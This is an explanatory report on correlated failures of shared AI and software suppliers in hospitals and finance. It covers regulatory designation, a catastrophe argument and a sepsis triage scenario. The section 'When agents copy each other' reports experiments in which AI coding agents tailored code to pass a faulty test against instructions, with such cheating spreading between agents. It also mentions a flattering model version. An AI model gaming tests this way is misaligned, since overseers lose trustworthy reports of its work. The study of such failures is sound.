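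Hospitals already depend on companies that financial regulators supervise. Microsoft runs Dragon Copilot for clinicians as well as cloud services for banks, and Oracle supplies the record system that failed at six veterans' hospitals. But the UK government says this oversight covers only important services to the financial sector. Hospitals will also benefit if Microsoft improves how it tests updates across all of Azure, but not if it fixes something only for banks.

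US health agencies regulate products and hospitals, but they don't regulate a company based on how many hospitals depend on it. The FDA can recall a faulty device whether one hospital uses it or a thousand. ONC can withdraw certification from a record system, but this would also hurt the hospitals that use it, because they need certified software for some Medicare programs. Neither agency has a list of which hospitals would lose their AI scribes if one model failed. Researchers can scan hospitals from the internet for signs of an outage, but a scan can't detect a scribe that leaves out the word "stop".

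The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2025, partly to let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including the NHS. The bill mainly concerns attacks and disruptions, so it would be more useful after an outage than after an error that goes unnoticed.

Health care rules modeled on the financial ones would cost money. Twelve of the 62 organizations that responded to the British proposals said the regulators had underestimated the costs, though none supplied its own estimate. Nine warned that suppliers might pass the costs on to customers. The regulators still expected a net benefit of £5 million to £62 million a year, and noted that one failed computer migration at the bank TSB in 2018 had cost £387.5 million. Those figures don't apply to hospitals, because the main benefit there would be fewer injured patients, and nobody knows how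 many injuries shared faults cause.

Supervision could also strengthen the largest companies. Twelve respondents worried that banks would treat designation as a mark of quality and move to designated suppliers, making the system more concentrated. Others feared that the extra burden would put designated suppliers at a disadvantage or drive them away from financial customers. The regulators considered both effects unlikely. They expected compliance costs to offset some of the advantage, and they forbid suppliers to advertise designation as an endorsement. DORA lets companies volunteer for designation, which a company would have little reason to do if it saw designation only as a burden. Three products already dominate the scribe market among hospitals that use Epic, so even a small advantage for the leaders would matter.

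To prevent false reassurance, the regulators repeat that designation doesn't make a supplier safer. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that designation is not the same as authorization and that banks remain responsible for their own checks. Hospital staff might find this harder to remember. A doctor who hears that the government supervises the AI scribe's supplier may read the next draft note less carefully, even though the supervisor has never checked any of the scribe's notes.

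Shelby argues that the financial rules also have a weakness when applied to AI, because they define intolerable disruption by how long a service is down. A lending model that gives wrong answers on time would therefore pass. Shelby proposes deciding in advance what level of error counts as a failure and monitoring the model's inputs and results against that level.

A regulator could count it as an incident when an AI scribe makes more than a set number of serious errors per 10,000 notes, even if the service never stopped. The supplier would then have to measure errors in signed notes as well as drafts, so hospitals would need to share data about what their doctors corrected and missed. Setting the limit would be difficult because some specialties have longer and more complicated visits than others.

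The shared report form is the part of the financial system that hospitals could copy soonest and most cheaply. The Bank of England's *PS7/26* describes how British financial regulators merged three incident reports into one, aligned it with international standards, made more of its fields optional and set up a single website for submitting it. With a similar form, a hospital could send one report to the supplier, the patient safety organization and, if a medical device is involved, the FDA. The form would need few questions for the nurse and a compulsory version number that the software fills in.

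## Could a shared AI failure become a catastrophe?

Accidental failures in shared hospital software have disrupted hundreds of hospitals in a day and given wrong results to hundreds of thousands of patients, but nobody has shown that one of them killed people in large numbers. A catastrophe would be far worse, such as a failure that kills thousands of people or stops essential services across a country for weeks. The argument that shared AI could cause one has five premises:

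1. Many sectors use a few AI models.
2. A fault in a model, or in the service that runs it, reaches many institutions together.
3. Nobody finds and repairs the fault in time.
4. The institutions can't work safely without the AI.
5. Severe harm follows.

### How strong is each premise?

The first premise is largely true. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that applications built on a small number of models affect billions of users. Shelby reports that Britain's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing as a way AI could threaten the financial system. However, the number of users doesn't show how much they depend on a model. A bank can manage for a week without a model it uses to draft emails, but may not manage without one it uses to stop fraud.

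The second premise is well supported for outages, which have already disabled AI products for many customers at once. The evidence is weaker for silent errors, because a mistake that is dangerous in one sector, such as confusing two drug names in a hospital, may not matter in another, such as banking.

The third premise is also weak for outages, since everyone notices them and engineers usually repair them within hours or days. A silent error can last much longer. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals with 500 deaths each a year, and a shared fault raises deaths by 1%. Each hospital would have five extra deaths, while chance alone typically moves its yearly total by about 22. The country would have 5,000 extra deaths, while chance typically moves the national total by only about 700. A statistician might therefore spot the rise, but a bad flu season could easily hide it.

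The evidence is mixed on whether institutions can fall back on human work when AI fails. Hospitals can work on paper for hours, but a clinic that has reorganized around an AI tool may no longer have enough staff or skill to replace it. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a theoretical model of financial markets (2026), suggests that a monoculture could be harder to leave than to enter because human judgment deteriorates while institutions rely on AI.

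The fifth premise has the least evidence. The best figure is an estimate that ransomware attacks kill one US Medicare patient a month, which is far fewer than thousands. But most of those attacks left neighboring hospitals working, whereas a shared fault could disable them too. The last two premises are therefore more likely if the second is true.

### The case for concern

According to Bengio and colleagues, a developer can't easily track how customers in different sectors use its model, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Repairing the model later can disrupt everyone who depends on it. Bengio and colleagues explain how a failure could spread but don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that little research existed on predicting or preventing such failures.

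In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with AI agents, which not only produce text but also take actions such as sending orders. They expect networks of agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. If many of the agents run on a few similar models, they will share weaknesses. Agents can also pass errors to one another.

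In a small experiment, Hammond's team had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Medical text could go through a similar chain if one AI tool drafts a visit note, another turns it into a referral letter, and a third summarizes the letter. GPT-3.5 is very old, and some of the prompts asked for humor, so current clinical tools should lose much less information. Still, someone who compared each version only with the previous one could miss how much the text had changed from the original.

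*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the most mathematical case for this risk. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. They show that a shared fault makes extreme losses more likely however many agents there are, and that agents can fail together even when each uses a different model.

In this second case, each agent does some harm through its own mistakes, averaging μ. It also adds a fraction λ of the group's average harm, because it copies or defers to the others. For a large group,

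average harm = μ / (1 − λ)

Suppose μ is 0.15, and λ rises from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress because agents defer to each other more. Average harm is then 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.375 under stress. If stress occurs 3% of the time, the overall average is 0.173, but the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.292. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that figure, because they all become more deferential together. Dividing them into separate groups helps only if the groups come under stress at different times, which is unlikely in a market panic.

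Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, and they warn against reading them as forecasts. The early evidence on λ is fairly reassuring. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. But agents told to maximize profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The result depends on agents deferring more under stress, which nobody has yet tested.

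*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also gives reason to doubt how much a variety of models would help. In its simulated financial markets, misleading information made language models fail together, and the market's tracking error was five to seven times as high as with random noise alone. Using models from more suppliers did not remove the main cause.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the shared part of the risk. This is true of the irreversible actions in their model, because they assume that review comes too late to stop them. The conclusion fits a payment that nobody can recall better than a scribe's note, which a doctor can correct before the patient takes the wrong drug.

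### Reasons to doubt it

The strongest reason to doubt that a shared AI failure could become a catastrophe is that past disruptions have tended to be short. Most of the disruptions that researchers detected after the CrowdStrike crash ended within hours. Microsoft recovered most of the missing Dragon Copilot notes by the next morning, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o after three days. Even the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading algorithms helped wipe out nearly $1 trillion in market value, was brief.

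Shared systems are also quick to repair once someone finds the fault, and Hedden and Raghavan expect faults to be easier to find when there is a single algorithm. Developers reportedly keep connections to a second model provider in case the first fails. The worst faults tend to be the easiest to notice. If a triage tool sent every patient with a heart attack home, staff would probably switch it off the same day. Companies also learn from failures, as CrowdStrike did when it began releasing files in stages.

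These are good reasons to expect that most outages will remain manageable, but they are less convincing for silent errors. Oracle's wrong drug codes went unnoticed for more than two years, and a backup connection would not have helped.

The record is also too short to rule out rare events. Hospitals have relied on shared software for about 30 years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. At 5% a year, that chance would still be 21%. In addition, for most of that time software provided information and people made the decisions.

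### How AI differs from older shared software

| Property of AI | What changes | Effect on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied answers to the same input | Two hospitals can get different results from one model | Lowers it for individual mistakes |
| Remote updates | A supplier can change the model for everyone on its own servers | Raises it, but also speeds up repair |
| Use across sectors | Hospitals, banks and emergency services can depend on one model | Raises it between sectors |
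| Autonomous action | The system acts before a person has checked its answer | Raises it |
| Exposure to a common attack | One method may work against every product built on a model | Raises it |
| Fewer people able to take over | Several institutions may be unable to cope at the same time | Raises it for harm, though not for the faults themselves |

Varied answers give only partial protection. If a scribe randomly omits a detail from 2% of notes and a patient mentions that detail to two doctors, there is only a 0.04% chance that both notes omit it. QRISK2, by contrast, would have repeated its error every time. But if an update raises the scribe's error rate from 1% to 2%, errors will still double at every hospital that uses it.

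Whether a shared AI failure becomes a catastrophe probably depends most on whether the AI can act autonomously. If 100 doctors see the same wrong dose on a screen, some will question it, which keeps the error from harming every patient. An agent that sends the order itself removes that variation in response. Reed and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models may also choose the same strategy, even if their owners never agreed to it. Financial regulators have tools for managing risks to the whole system, but designed them for human failures.

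An attacker can also time a failure for the worst moment, when an accident would happen only by chance. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more institutions adopt it, if the attacker's reward grows with each additional institution but the resources needed for the attack do not.

### Seven outages in a week

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes serious technical failures at seven large organizations between November 11 and 17, 2026. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed worldwide on November 11. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such grounding in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security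 Agency (NSA) had theirs the next day.

Nobody has found a common cause for these failures, although they look correlated. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked.

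A cluster of outages can happen by chance. If large organizations have an average of two newsworthy outages a week, seven or more will occur in the same week about once in four years. That average is only a guess, and reporters may pay more attention to small outages after several big ones.

The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI agents helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that 70% of websites use, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). The FBI advised website operators to go offline if they couldn't install the fix immediately. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly after this work, including at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who agreed. The NSA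 itself said that the network went down during routine maintenance, which could include installing such a fix. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

AI can therefore make outages more correlated, even when no AI model fails, by giving thousands of organizations a reason to change the same software at once. Making the changes may still have been safer, because some of the flaws were more than ten years old and an attacker who found them first could have attacked many websites at once. The British government took some limited services offline during the work but reported no effect on large, critical public services.

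### When agents copy each other

Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

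When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

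The model did not change during the experiment, so contact between agents must have spread the cheating. Running every agent in these networks on the same OpenAI model probably helped it spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. A network of different models might therefore stop the spread, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

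Rejecting a bad answer did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Nobody has tested whether AI tools that read patient records behave the same way. If they do, marking a note as wrong may not be enough, and hospitals may have to hide it from the tools. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the large networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

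These experiments are a long way from a catastrophe. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, however, the effect lasted when agents got a second problem in the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the rest.

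### One scenario and where it would stop

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI triage tools from several companies, all built on the same model. An update makes the model underestimate the danger of sepsis in older people who don't have a fever. Each hospital sees two such patients a day, and the tools wrongly give one in four a low priority. If the delay raises a patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points, the fault kills 20 people a day across the country, or 3,600 in six months, but each hospital has only about one extra death every seven weeks.

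For this to happen, the update would have to pass its tests, perhaps because nearly all the test patients with sepsis had a fever. The companies would have to adopt it at about the same time, although many could stay on an older version. The tools would have to rank patients without a nurse's independent check, which is probably the condition furthest from current practice. Doctors would also have to mistake the deaths for ordinary sepsis deaths, without anyone comparing them by model version.

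The table shows what would happen if one of these conditions failed.

| Where it stops | Extra deaths in six months |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3,600 |
| The hospitals are split equally among four models, and only one has the fault | 900 |
| Nurses correct four out of five of the wrong rankings | 720 |
| Reports sorted by model version reveal the fault after 30 days, and the supplier reverses the update | 600 |
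| Hospitals first run the new version in the background, and someone investigates why it ranks these patients lower | Close to none |

The last measure works best because hospitals don't have to wait for deaths to detect the error. If 50 hospitals ran both versions for comparison, they would find about 25 patients a day whom the new version ranked much too low.

Nagaraj and Lee, discussing a similar group of triage tools, recommend that a person approve high-risk decisions before they take effect. In this scenario, the rule would have to cover patients whom the AI classifies as low-risk, since those are the ones in danger. They also point out that a change in the mix of patients can bring more serious cases just when staff have the least time to correct the AI.

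Several imperfect safeguards could prevent most of the deaths. If the hospitals used four models, nurses corrected four-fifths of the errors and reports revealed the fault in 30 days, the total would fall from 3,600 to 30. However, the fault would probably take longer to notice if it caused fewer deaths. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards work independently. If nurses come to trust the AI's rankings, they will correct and report fewer mistakes.
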